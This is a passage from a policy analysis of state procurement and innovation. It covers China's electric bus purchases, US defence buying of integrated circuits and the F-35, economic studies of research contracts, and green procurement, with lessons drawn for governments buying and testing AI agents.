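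Certification adds to the advantage of being first. A start-up that wins an early contract finds it easier to raise money, which it can use to outspend a rival that is still testing. This does no harm if the state checked the product carefully, because investors are then relying on good information. But if an agency bought the product to collect points, as agencies in Yantai could, investors may mistake the agency's compliance for a judgement of quality.

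### Electric vehicles for public fleets

Two other kinds of purchasing continued after the catalogues were withdrawn. The government encouraged state-owned enterprises to buy newly developed Chinese machinery, and it ran demonstration programmes for emerging technologies. In Li's example of the machinery policy, state construction companies in Shanghai bought Chinese tunnel-boring machines with a subsidy that Li judged too small to cover the risk. The best-documented demonstration programme was for electric vehicles, including hybrids and fuel-cell vehicles.

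Four ministries launched China's new energy vehicles program in January 2009. *Public procurement for innovation elements in the Chinese new energy vehicles program* (Li, Georghiou and Rigby, 2015) describes how it paid public bodies and state-owned transport companies in 25 cities to buy the vehicles, with a target of around 1,000 in each city by 2012. In six of the cities, private buyers could also claim a subsidy.

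The subsidy came with conditions on vehicle performance. Buyers had to choose from a ministry's catalogue of approved models. To qualify, a hybrid bus had to use at least 10% less fuel than a comparable ordinary bus, and the manufacturer had to guarantee the battery and other key parts for at least three years or 150,000 kilometres. Makers of key components also needed a minimum production capacity. In the earlier worked example, a seller had good reason to test its product only if it bore enough of the harm from failures. A warranty makes the manufacturer bear some of the cost of repairs, but not the harm to passengers when a bus doesn't come.

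By the end of 2012 the programme had put 27,400 vehicles on the road, and public bodies had bought about 23,000 of them. For comparison, Beijing had used around 500 such vehicles at the 2008 Olympics. These figures are the best evidence in the Chinese record that state purchasing increased deployment, although private buyers are a poor baseline because most cities offered them no subsidy.

The cities nonetheless met only about 26% of their combined targets for public and private use. Shenzhen alone had promised 24,000 vehicles. But the 23,000 public purchases across 25 cities were not far from the 1,000 or so per city that the ministries had originally asked for. Much of the shortfall came from promises that cities made to impress the central government, which intended to drop the slowest participants by the end of the third year. Li and colleagues warn that such competition leads to overcommitment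 and low-quality expansion. By October 2011 the ministry's catalogue contained more than 400 models from 76 manufacturers, many of which could not yet produce on a large scale.

#### Jinan

The city of Jinan wanted 100 new buses for China's National Games in October 2009. It chose hybrids over fully electric buses because the technology was more mature, the price was lower and the city had no time to build charging stations. Officials compared the bidders' designs without testing finished vehicles. A manufacturer from the same province won an order for 80 buses in March, with delivery due by the end of July.

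The manufacturer asked for an extension to the end of September and still could not build all the buses to its own design in time. The bus company was also nervous about using such a new product during the Games. The parties agreed that the manufacturer would temporarily fit imported engines, controllers and batteries. After the Games, it gradually replaced them with its own, and by early 2010 all 80 buses had Chinese components.

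The manufacturer had to make that change to collect the subsidy, because Chinese firms had to have designed at least two of the three key components. This ownership condition worked against reliability, since the buyer had trusted the imported parts when failure would have been most embarrassing, and the seller then had to remove them from buses that were carrying passengers. But according to a manager at the bus company, after more than a year the buses were running about as often as ordinary ones, at a rate of 98%, and using 26% less fuel.

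When the company ordered another 100 hybrids at the end of 2010, it drew on its early use of the first ones and tested more strictly, having experts examine a prototype before it bought. They suggested a different battery configuration to suit the routes, which saved more fuel. The same manufacturer won the contract, at about 900,000 yuan per bus, down from roughly 1.09 million the first time.

#### Shenzhen

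Shenzhen had started smaller. In 2008 it put 30 hybrid buses on three routes and lent 20 plug-in cars to government departments. BYD, the local company that made the cars, set up a team to visit the users, collect complaints and fix problems. The changes were modest, such as a dashboard that showed the battery level more clearly. Fifty cars of a later, all-electric BYD model then worked as taxis for a year and covered 3 million kilometres in total.

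The city bought 2,011 vehicles for the Universiade, an international student sports event held in August 2011. It invited well-known manufacturers to tender and chose two local ones, BYD and Wuzhoulong, partly because their income would add to the city's GDP. Most were single-deck hybrid buses (1,350), the type Wuzhoulong had supplied for the trial. The city bought only 20 double-deck hybrids and 26 electric vans with exchangeable batteries, both types new to China. It also bought 200 of BYD's all-electric buses, which had not been part of the trial. Li and colleagues cite energy figures for these buses from BYD's own tests.

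Li and colleagues report that the vehicles performed very well at the games, and record no serious breakdowns, battery fires or warranty claims in either city. But their study could hardly have found many. They interviewed ten officials, suppliers and operators, most of whom had an interest in the programme's success, and they finished in May 2011, before the Shenzhen games began. A three-year warranty on Jinan's first buses would have lasted until 2012, and one on vehicles that cities bought in 2012 would have lasted until 2015. A fair test of reliability would compare the operators' repair records with those of ordinary buses over the vehicles' whole working lives.

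Li and colleagues criticise both cities for restricting competition, in technology as well as price, by favouring local firms, and they expect wasteful overcapacity as a result. A manufacturer that can count on orders from its own city has less reason to match a better bus from elsewhere.

### Purchasing rules since 2024

China has since rebuilt parts of the policy in forms that are harder for trading partners to challenge. In 2024 the finance ministry introduced cooperative innovation procurement. An agency that can't find what it needs on the market sets a development goal, shares the cost and risk of the research with suppliers, and buys an agreed quantity of the product if the research succeeds. The EU's pre-commercial procurement, by contrast, stops before the purchase. The Chinese method is better for reliability than the catalogues were, because the buyer sees prototypes and test results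 before delivery, but the protection still depends on the tests the agency writes into the contract.

Since 1 January 2026, goods made in China have also received a 20% price deduction when they compete with goods made elsewhere for government contracts. An agency therefore treats a domestic bid of 1.25 million yuan as if it were 1 million. The preference depends on where a product is made, not who owns its patents, so foreign-owned factories in China can benefit. Baden describes 2010 drafts with the same outline, including a 20% threshold for deciding when domestic goods were too expensive.

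Li, Wu and Li (2025) report that the value of published government contracts rose from 61.2 billion yuan in 2015 to 867.3 billion in 2022, when key digital technology made up more than a quarter of the total. Wei and colleagues note that the Communist Party's proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026 call for more government purchasing of indigenous-innovation products. This revives the name of the policy that the government cancelled in 2011. The new price deduction is at least twice the old margin of 5–10%, and a product no longer needs a certificate of reliability to receive it.

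## What does US defence purchasing show about speed and reliability?

The US Department of Defense plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion on its costliest weapon programmes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews these programmes every year, most recently in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Decades of defence audits show what happens after a state buys early better than China's catalogues do, because they record delays, repairs and breakdowns as well as orders. The early purchase of integrated circuits went very well, while that of the F-35 fighter has gone much worse.

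### Integrated circuits in the 1960s

An integrated circuit combines several transistors and other parts on one piece of silicon. The first ones were slow, replaced only a handful of parts and cost many times as much as equivalent separate transistors, according to *1962*, a page by the Computer History Museum. Military and space engineers wanted them anyway, because small size and low power use mattered more to them than price. In 1961 Harvey Cragon of Texas Instruments built the Air Force a demonstration computer in which 587 circuits did the work of 8,500 transistors and other parts.

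The big orders for integrated circuits came from two programmes, NASA's Apollo guidance computer and the Air Force's Minuteman II nuclear missile. Autonetics, which built the missile's guidance system, gave Texas Instruments a contract for 13 custom circuits in late 1962. By 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user of integrated circuits, according to the Computer History Museum. The website History of Computer Communications reproduces the economist Richard Nelson's figures for the whole market.

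| Year | Sold to the US government ($ million) | Sold to other customers ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Government purchases of integrated circuits rose every year, but the government's share of sales fell because other customers' purchases grew from about $1 million in 1963 to $197 million in 1968. Estimates of the share vary. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) put the military's share of 1964 sales at about 65%, and FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) repeats a claim that NASA alone was buying 60% by the mid-1960s. The NASA figure can't be right for 1965, when Autonetics bought $16 million of circuits for Minuteman II, about 20% of all shipments,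 and no other programme bought more.

The price of a chip fell from $32 in 1961 to $1.25 in 1971, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan, quoted in FedTech. That is a fall of about 28% a year, and Kaplan credits large-scale production for the drop. Government orders made that scale possible in the early years, but nobody can say how far the price would have fallen if manufacturers had waited for commercial customers.

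#### What the buyers specified and tested

A Minuteman missile in its silo had to be ready to launch at the first sign of an attack. Its gyroscopes took hours to warm up, so much of the electronics had to run continuously, possibly for years. To get parts this reliable, Autonetics proposed in 1960 to station its own specialists in each component manufacturer's plant to watch its work. It gave every component a serial number and kept a record of how each was made. Electronic Design's *Firms Seek Ultrareliability For Minuteman Missile Program* describes a massive amount of paperwork and calls the programme a milestone in reliability. Autonetics started the programme two years before ordering the integrated circuits, so the circuit makers had a customer that already knew how to supervise its suppliers.

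Inspecting the factory also got round a problem that AI agents share. Showing that failures are very rare takes thousands of flawless uses, and the missile's first-stage motor case was too large and expensive to test that many times. According to *A "Case" History in the Minuteman Reliability Program*, Thiokol, which made the motor, and the Allison division of General Motors instead monitored and analysed the manufacturing process, and got highly reliable cases without first demonstrating the required reliability by test.

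NASA relied more on testing the parts themselves. It paid Grumman, an aircraft manufacturer, to spend ten months working out how integrated circuits fail and which tests would identify those likely to fail. Grumman turned the results into a standard acceptance test, which a product must pass before the buyer takes delivery or pays.

For Apollo, NASA's contractor Raytheon bought more than 200,000 logic circuits of one type for the first version of the guidance computer, and more than 800,000 of another for the second. EEJournal reports that no guidance computer failed during an Apollo mission. Only about 20 of the computers flew on crewed missions, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Twenty successes in a row rule out a failure rate above about 14% per flight, but not one of 5%. Results from the hundreds of thousands of circuits tested on the ground would be much stronger evidence.

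Integrated circuits are the best example of a state purchase that brought a technology into use sooner and made it more dependable. The buyers had a strong motive to insist on both, because if a circuit failed in a silo, the Air Force had a missile that might not launch. A benefits office that buys a poor AI agent, by contrast, passes much of the harm to claimants.

### Buying the F-35 during testing

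Concurrency means buying and fielding a system while it is still being developed and tested. The opposite approach is "fly before you buy", in which the buyer tests a working prototype under realistic conditions before ordering in quantity. Concurrency can save years if the tests go well. If they reveal a fault, the manufacturer has to repair the units it has already delivered, and the repair cost rises with every unit built before the fault is found.

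The best-known example is the F-35, which Lockheed Martin builds for the US armed forces and their allies. In 2009 GAO compared the planned purchases with the planned flight tests.

| Year | Aircraft bought so far | Flight tests completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 30 | 2% |
| 2010 | 62 | 9% |
| 2011 | 132 | 34% |
| 2012 | 241 | 62% |
| 2013 | 360 | 88% |
| 2014 | 506 | 100% |

The Pentagon expected other methods to find many of the faults that test pilots would normally find, but GAO warned that nobody had shown those methods could replace so much flight testing.

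By 2013 the programme expected to spend $1.7 billion over ten years of production on fixing problems found in testing, according to GAO, and about two-thirds of development testing was still to come. At that point the Pentagon planned to buy 289 aircraft for $57.8 billion before flight testing ended. The 2009 plan would have bought 360 for about the same money.

The $1.7 billion repair bill leaves out aircraft that aren't worth repairing. *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans*, by POGO, an advocacy group that campaigns against waste in defence spending, identified 108 early F-35s that the armed forces might never upgrade. A supporter of concurrency could call the repair bill alone, which is only 3% of $57.8 billion, a fair price for having the aircraft years earlier. POGO quotes Frank Kendall, a former head of Pentagon purchasing, who called the overlap "acquisition malpractice".

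US law is supposed to let the armed forces buy only a small first batch, known as low-rate initial production, before operational testing ends. POGO points out that the F-35 was officially still at this stage when Lockheed Martin expected to build more than 90 in a single year. Defense One (2022) quoted GAO as saying that the Pentagon was buying up to 152 a year with development still unfinished. Buyers can get round a rule like this if it doesn't set a maximum number.

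The F-35's original development programme ended in March 2024, more than a decade late and $250 billion over its first estimate, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). The Pentagon then repeated the pattern with an upgrade, accepting new jets that had the upgraded computers but lacked finished software, according to AVweb's *F-35 Continues to Face Major Delays*. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of time that F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67% to 44%, and the share for all of their missions fell from 38% to 25% (GAO, 2026). Air Force officials attributed part of the 2025 fall to new jets waiting for software, and the rest to problems such as scarce parts and corrosion, according to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026).

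Concurrency therefore explains only part of the F-35's poor readiness. But the case shows why counting deliveries is a bad way to measure deployment. A jet waiting for its software counts as delivered, and so would an agent that an office has bought but can't trust with a live claim.

The F-35 contracts also paid for speed, but the incentives worked badly. The programme gave contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in bonuses to encourage punctual delivery. GAO found that a contractor could deliver up to 60 days late and still collect some of the money. According to AVweb, Lockheed Martin delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days.

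### Programmes that start before the design is ready

GAO has compared weapon programmes that proved their designs early with programmes that didn't. In 2020 it found that three practices were associated with significantly better results.

| Practice | Growth in cost per unit: with / without | Growth in schedule: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Review the preliminary design of the whole system before development starts | −13.1% / 33.6% | 11.6% / 46.3% |
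| Release at least 90% of the drawings by the critical design review, late in the design stage | −5.5% / 45.1% | 10.3% / 50.3% |
| Test a prototype of the whole system by the critical design review | No significant difference | 13.3% / 43.2% |

These differences are large, but they come from few programmes. GAO based the previous year's analysis on 17 programmes and called the work exploratory. Easier projects are more likely to have their drawings ready on time and to stay within budget, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the projects were. GAO measured cost and delay here, but not how often the weapons failed.

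The Navy committed more than $3.4 billion to six frigates before finishing their basic and functional design, then stopped work on four of them in November 2025. According to GAO, the Army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that did not meet soldiers' needs and will now go into storage. The Army discovered the problem before issuing the headsets, so they did no harm in combat.

In 2026 the average major defence programme takes more than 12 years to deliver anything usable. Congress created a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, for programmes that should finish within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 had started with immature technology, and that this was hindering their progress. It recommended that these programmes begin with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

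Defence purchasing can also fail by being too slow. The Space Force cancelled a new control system for GPS satellites in April 2026 after 13 years of development and more than $7 billion. GAO contrasts such cases with leading companies, which review a product's prospects at least every six months, test prototypes with users and hold back most of the money until they have a basic version that works. These companies get products out faster than the Pentagon does and test more before they commit, which suggests that a buyer doesn't have to choose between speed and testing.

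### The independent test office

The office that wants a weapon has reasons to see it pass its tests. Congress therefore created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 as an independent office that reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. Congress acted after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The test office oversees operational tests, in which troops use a weapon in conditions close to combat.

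In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. Of those 126 posts, 106 were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number of civilian staff had recovered to 45 by September 2025. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). That is about 2.5 programmes for each civilian before the cuts and 3.8 after, not counting military staff and contractors. As of February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on the fast route.

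Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or finished testing. But staff told GAO that they now had more programmes than before, some in fields they didn't know, and feared that the armed forces would use the fast route to avoid tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. It identified no weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office had missed.

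This is weak reassurance, because the shrunken office is the one most likely to find such a fault. The public is also less likely to hear about it, because the office removed its annual reports from its website in the summer of 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that the office did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons and cost $300 million a year. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. His argument has some merit, because soldiers who wait 12 years for a weapon also face risk. But GAO attributes many of the delays to immature technology, and cutting testers won't make that technology mature sooner.

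A better reform would bring testers in earlier. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the Pentagon's policies lag behind its plans to modernise testing. According to the Office of Senator Warren, GAO also found that the policies covering most weapons spending largely omitted early involvement of testers.

### What economists have measured

Economists have studied defence spending with better comparisons than the auditors had, but they mostly look at research money and innovation. None of the three main studies measures how reliable a product is in use.

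#### Research funding

*The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) examines whether government research money replaces what companies would have spent anyway, using data on industries across OECD countries and on individual French firms. Governments may fund industries that are already growing, which would make the funding look more effective than it is. The study therefore uses predicted changes in defence research spending, which depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's prospects. According to the working paper, a 10% rise in government-funded research led to a 5–6% rise in privately funded research, and the extra private research raised productivity.

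This is good evidence that defence research money stimulates more research. It doesn't show whether a purchase would do the same, or whether the firms spent the money on testing.

#### Open and narrow calls

From 2018 the Air Force ran two kinds of competition side by side for small-business research awards. Conventional calls specified the product the Air Force wanted, while open calls let firms suggest their own ideas. In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) compared firms that narrowly won an award with firms that narrowly lost in the same competition. These firms are probably much alike, so later differences between them probably result from the award.

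Winning an open award made a firm more likely to innovate commercially and made the military more likely to adopt its technology. Winning a conventional award did neither, but it raised the firm's chances of winning more conventional awards. In an earlier version of their paper, Howell and colleagues found that awards also helped innovation in conventional competitions with less specific topics, which suggests that narrow topics were at least part of the problem.

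Howell and colleagues' findings need not conflict with the Minuteman case, in which Autonetics ordered 13 particular circuits and watched its suppliers closely. They studied research awards to small firms, whereas Autonetics was buying a product with a known use. A buyer can also let firms propose their own approaches while setting strict requirements that a product must meet before it goes into service. For example, a benefits office could invite any approach to reducing its backlog and test every agent on the same set of claims.

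#### The promise of an order

Some research contracts come with an unwritten promise that the firm with the best technology will get the production contract without competing for it. Belenzon and Cioaca call this guaranteed demand. In *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* (2025), they used $4.2 trillion of US government contracts matched to publicly traded firms and found that firms with government research contracts also invested more in their own scientific research. In an earlier version, *Buyers of First Resort* (2022), they measured research by scientific publications and patents. To separate the effect of contracts from the qualities of the firms that win them, they used changes in funding that individual firms didn't control, such as windfalls that agencies received from Congress and the shift in priorities after the Cold War.

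The promise of an order could also reduce the pressure to be first. In the earlier example, a seller released its agent untested because it would have lost the contract by waiting. If the order goes to whoever has shown the best technology, a careful seller loses less by waiting. Belenzon and Cioaca argue from a theoretical model that a buyer who combines research and production in this way can get higher quality at lower total cost, if the research firm can also make the product. They also found that the effect has weakened as the government has increasingly awarded the two kinds of contract separately.

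Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government*, found that only 7.5% of firms ever received a contract in the top quarter by value. Research contracts were linked to later production orders only when large or vertically integrated firms (those that both develop and manufacture) won the orders without competition. A state that buys agents this way would probably favour the biggest AI companies and find it harder to switch suppliers.

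### How software agents differ

Large orders made integrated circuits cheaper because manufacturers had to build factories and learn to run them. An AI agent costs money to run but almost nothing to copy, so a big government order does less to lower its price. The main reason to buy agents early is what the seller learns from the purchases.

Agents are also much cheaper to repair than fighters. A seller can correct a fault once and send the fix to every customer the same day, with no equivalent of the $1.7 billion rework bill. This makes concurrency easier to defend for agents than for aircraft. However, an update can't reverse the effects of payments an agent has already stopped, and software can arrive late, as it did for F-35 pilots and the Space Force.

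The biggest disadvantage of agents compared with circuits is that they are harder to test. A machine can instantly check all eight input combinations of a three-input logic circuit, but no one can list every letter that a claimant might send. Circuits also tend to fail one at a time because of manufacturing flaws, so a test like Grumman's can remove the bad ones from a batch. Every copy of an agent has the same faults, so a fault that testing misses reaches every office at once.

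The Minuteman approach of inspecting how a product is made may therefore suit agents better than testing alone. A state could require the seller to share its test results, give notice of every change to the underlying model and record which version made each decision, much as Autonetics tracked parts by serial number. An office with an ordinary subscription gets little of this unless it asks. The buyer would also need to know what to look for. Grumman chose its tests only after working out how circuits fail, and engineers understand much less about which steps in building an agent cause which mistakes.

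## What does green public procurement show about writing a goal into purchases?

Green public procurement means buying goods and services that do less environmental damage than those an agency would otherwise buy. The market undersupplies clean products for much the same reason it may undersupply reliable agents. A bus operator doesn't pay for the harm its exhaust does to people along the route, and the seller of an agent may not pay when a wrong decision leaves a claimant short of rent. European and American governments have written environmental goals into purchases for more than twenty years. Economists have followed some of the firms and cities involved and have good evidence on how sellers respond when a buyer asks for something besides a low price.

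### Minimum requirements and award criteria

A buyer can write a goal into a tender as a minimum requirement, which a bid must meet to be considered, or as an award criterion, which earns a bid points when the buyer compares it with others. Norway used both in a 2010 competition to run a car ferry for ten years, which Krieger and Zipperer (2021) describe in *Does Green Public Procurement Trigger Environmental Innovations?* The ferry had to be at least 15–20% more energy-efficient than the existing diesel one. Bids that met this requirement were scored 60% on price, 24% on energy use, 10% on emissions and 6% on innovation. The shipbuilder Fjellstrand won with the world's first large all-electric ferry, and by 2018 it had 53 more orders for the same type.

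An award criterion lets a bidder make up for a weak product with a low price. For example, a benefits office might give 60 points for price and 40 for reliability. The cheapest bid would get all 60 price points, and a bid costing 1.5 times as much would get 60 ÷ 1.5 = 40.

| Bid | Price | Price points | Reliability points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $1.0 million | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Agent B | $1.5 million | 40 | 34 | 74 |

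The office buys the much less reliable agent. Also requiring at least 20 reliability points would have excluded agent A. But a minimum alone gives a seller no reason to score 34 when 20 is enough, which is why the Norwegian combination makes sense.

EU law once left it unclear whether public buyers could score environmental qualities. In 2002 the EU's Court of Justice let Helsinki favour a bus operator that offered low noise and nitrogen oxide emissions. In a 2003 case about Austria's electricity supply, it accepted that buyers could favour power from renewable sources, which concerns how the product is made. The same judgment ruled out criteria that gave buyers no way to check bidders' claims. These rulings suggest that an agency could give points for how a seller develops and tests its agent, much as Autonetics supervised its suppliers' factories, as long as the agency can verify it.

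### What firms did after winning green contracts

Krieger and Zipperer matched a representative survey of German firms with the EU's database of large public contracts by firm name and address. The survey covered 6,373 firms and asked about the three years up to 2008 or 2014. Krieger and Zipperer then read the award criteria of all 4,764 contracts these firms won and classed 242 of them, won by 94 firms, as green.

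The study used difference in differences, the method Warner applied to Chinese patents. Firms that win green contracts may already be greener, so the model allows for a constant gap between firms that won one at some point between 2006 and 2015 and firms that never did. It estimates a contract's effect as the extra innovation, beyond that gap, in the three years around the win, after accounting for size, industry, research activity and patents.

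Winning a green contract raised the probability that a firm introduced a more environmentally friendly product by 20 percentage points. The average probability across the sample was 35%. As a check, Krieger and Zipperer looked at firms that won their first recorded green contracts only after 2008, and found they had been no more innovative than other firms up to that year. Public contracts without green criteria had, if anything, a slightly negative effect.

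The 20-point estimate is imprecise because only about 0.5% of the observations, or roughly 36, came from firms with a recent green contract. The data are compatible with an effect anywhere from about 2 to 38 points. The comparison by firm size is also imprecise. Krieger and Zipperer found an effect of 25 points among firms with fewer than 250 employees and no statistically significant effect among larger ones, but the estimate for larger firms was 11 points with a wide margin of error, so the difference may be due to chance. A real difference is plausible, though, because a single contract matters more to a small firm, and small firms that won green contracts were also 26 points more likely to name demand as a reason for their environmental innovations.

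The estimated effect on greener production processes was 10 points and not statistically significant. Krieger and Zipperer suggest that tenders may specify more about products than about how firms make them. Evidence from other countries suggests an effect of similar size. In *Demand-pull and environmental innovations* (2017), Ghisetti used a survey of 3,001 manufacturers in the EU, Switzerland and the United States, 308 of which had won a public contract that included an innovation. She compared each winner with the three most similar firms that had not won such a contract. The winners were 11 points more likely to use sustainable manufacturing technology or to plan to do so within a year.

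Ghisetti's survey took place at a single point in time, so she doesn't claim that the contracts caused the difference. She also didn't know whether the tenders mentioned the environment. Her result may therefore be due more to how innovative the firms were than to green criteria.

In the German study, a firm counted as innovative if it reported a greener product, even if the environmental benefit was low and the product was new only to that firm. The study did not measure emissions. The procurement criteria were often single words such as "environment" or "sustainability". The link between such brief criteria and reported greener products could mean that sellers respond to modest signals, or that winning a green contract made firms more inclined to describe their products as green.

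### Standards as a floor or a yardstick

A buyer that can't define a quality itself can borrow a definition from a voluntary standard, which an industry agrees on and no law requires. Krieger and Rainville (2025), in *The Effects of Public Procurement Requirements and Voluntary Standards*, distinguish two ways to do so. Under rigid threshold use, a bidder must meet the standard and gains nothing by exceeding it. Under flexible benchmark use, the buyer compares bids with the standard, and a bidder that exceeds it has a better chance of winning. They expect rigid use to discourage the biggest environmental improvements, because a seller can't recover the cost of exceeding the standard.

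They tested this with the 2021 round of the German survey, in which 5,127 firms rated how important various factors were in their decisions to introduce environmental innovations. The table shows how much more likely a firm was to report an innovation with a significant environmental benefit than firms that named neither factor as important.

| Factors the firm named as important | Difference in probability |
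|---|---|
| Public procurement requirements only | +13 points |
| Voluntary standards only | +16 points |
| Both | +18 points |

If standards and procurement requirements worked independently, firms that named both would be 29 points ahead, but they were only 18 points ahead. Krieger and Rainville take this 11-point gap as a sign that buyers mostly use standards rigidly. For innovations with only a minor benefit, standards were associated with a 15-point increase, while procurement requirements had no clear effect.

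The data can't distinguish rigid from flexible use. A simpler explanation for the shortfall is that a standard and a public contract can push a firm towards the same greener pump, and the firm then introduces only one pump. Firms that had introduced no environmental innovation had little reason to name anything as a driver of it, which probably inflates all three figures. Only 216 firms named procurement requirements but not standards.

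Krieger and Rainville found the effect of procurement requirements mainly among larger firms, while the earlier study found it among small ones. The two results may still be compatible. Nearly nine in ten observations in the earlier study came from firms with fewer than 250 employees, so the larger half of a similar sample would still be mostly small and medium-sized firms.

Even if rigid standards hold back big improvements, a rigid threshold may suit AI agents better than it suits green technology. An environment ministry wants the cleanest bus anyone can build, so it misses possible improvements if bidders stop at the standard. A benefits office mainly needs to keep out agents that make too many mistakes. It can also give points for reliability above the threshold, as Norway did for energy use.

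Timing is a more serious problem. Krieger and Rainville note that committees usually take longer to write a standard than firms take to develop a product, so the available standards tend to describe mature technology. A ferry stays in service for decades, but the model behind an agent may be months old. An agency that writes a fixed standard into a three-year contract could end up testing for faults that newer agents no longer have and missing the ones they do.

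Longer lists of criteria aren't necessarily better either. Krieger and colleagues also counted the words in the lists of award criteria. Firms' innovation rose with the length of the list up to about six words and then fell, and between 19% and 27% of firms that won tenders with such criteria were beyond that point, depending on the measure. Even at the best length, winners were only about as innovative as firms with no public contracts, so the criteria roughly cancelled out the disadvantage that goes with price-only tenders. A word count is a crude measure of what a buyer asked for, but long lists do make bids costlier to prepare and harder to compare.

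### When Germany let buyers ask for innovation

Germany changed its procurement law in 2009 so that agencies could explicitly ask for innovative products. *Public procurement as policy instrument for innovation* (Czarnitzki, Hünermund and Moshgbar, 2018) uses street lights to compare traditional and functional tenders. In a traditional tender, an agency orders 280 lamps with 70-watt sodium bulbs. In a functional tender, it asks for a certain brightness on 18 streets for about 11 hours a night, from lamps that last at least 100,000 hours and use 85% less energy than the current ones. Bidders can propose any technology that meets these requirements.

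Czarnitzki and colleagues studied 3,410 German firms, of which about 100 had carried out innovation as part of a public contract between 2010 and 2012. In that group, new products' share of sales was 8.7 percentage points higher than at otherwise similar firms. Ordinary public contracts made no difference. The result held in a smaller panel of firms followed over several years.

About 7 of the 8.7 points came from products that were new to the firm but already on the market. The effect on products new to the market was 1.7 points and not statistically significant. The average firm earned only 2% of its sales from such products, so the study can't rule out a large proportional increase. But the published version (2020) also concludes that the policy mainly encouraged incremental innovation. *Public Procurement, the Nature of Innovation, and Growth* (Arrieta Vidal and Zavala, 2026) finds a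 similar pattern in Germany, where firms more exposed to public procurement introduced slightly fewer products new to the market and earned slightly more from existing products.

Czarnitzki and colleagues attribute this to officials' caution, which they treat as an obstacle to innovation. An official may suffer personally for a purchase that fails, while the benefits of a success spread across many people. For a benefits office, though, this caution is a safeguard, because a cautious official will prefer an agent that has already worked somewhere else. A ministry that orders its offices to buy early weakens that safeguard, since officials can then get into trouble for waiting.

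When buyers asked for innovation, firms mostly took up technology that others had already developed, which is how products become widely deployed. It is unclear how far the technology spread beyond government, because the firms' turnover includes sales to public bodies, and Czarnitzki and colleagues couldn't separate these from sales to private customers.

### From public buildings to private ones

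Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, looked at private buyers directly. Between 2001 and 2008, some Californian cities began to require that new municipal buildings meet an environmental standard, usually LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), a certificate that a non-profit awards on a points system. The rules did not apply to private developers. Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 of these cities with 180 others with similar populations and shares of Toyota Prius cars, which they used as a sign of how green the residents were.

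Private developers in the cities with a rule registered about two more buildings a year for LEED than developers in the matched cities, an increase of about 30%. Neighbouring cities without their own rule had a smaller increase of about 12%. In cities with a rule, about nine more architects, engineers and other building professionals passed the LEED exam each year, a 22% increase.

Simcoe and Toffel considered three explanations for the effect and settled on coordination after ruling out the other two. Developers were waiting for architects who knew the standard, and architects were waiting for developers who wanted it. The city's own buildings gave architects a reason to learn it. If the rules had worked by making people aware of green building, the effect should have been larger in cities with greener residents, and it wasn't. If they had worked by making green materials and expertise cheaper,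 it should have been larger in small cities, where suppliers had more to gain from extra orders, but if anything it was larger in big ones.

The evidence for coordination is indirect, and some of the results are fragile. When Simcoe and Toffel followed the cities year by year, the increase in private registrations was no longer statistically significant in the cities with a rule, although it was in their neighbours. Building professionals in those neighbouring cities were already taking the exam at a higher rate before the rules came in. Developers who register a building are also declaring only that they intend to certify it.

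### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

An engineer can meter a ferry's energy use on one crossing, but an agent's rare mistakes show up only over thousands of claims. Some green tenders also include promises that are hard to check. A street lamp that burns for 11.2 hours a night takes more than 24 years to reach 100,000 hours, so no agency can confirm that promised lifetime before it pays. A manufacturer can still estimate how quickly the lamps wear out by running hundreds of them at once. Running hundreds of copies of an agent on the same claims, however, reveals little about how it will handle a kind of claim that nobody has tried.

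A seller can also meet criteria without serving their purpose. Developers earned LEED points for features as cheap as bike racks, and certification depended more on a building's design than on its later energy use. Certified buildings whose owners volunteered their data used 25–30% less energy than the national average, but owners with bad figures had less reason to volunteer them. Krieger and colleagues cite a survey of more than 700 German procurement officials, who named the difficulty of verifying environmental claims as a major obstacle to using environmental criteria. For AI agents, the equivalent of a bike rack would be a written AI policy or an untested shutdown procedure. Both are easy to score, and a seller can produce them without fixing any faults.

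A building also keeps the walls and windows it had when it was certified, but the model behind an agent can change. A reliability certificate for an agent would therefore have to name the model version and lapse when the seller replaces it.

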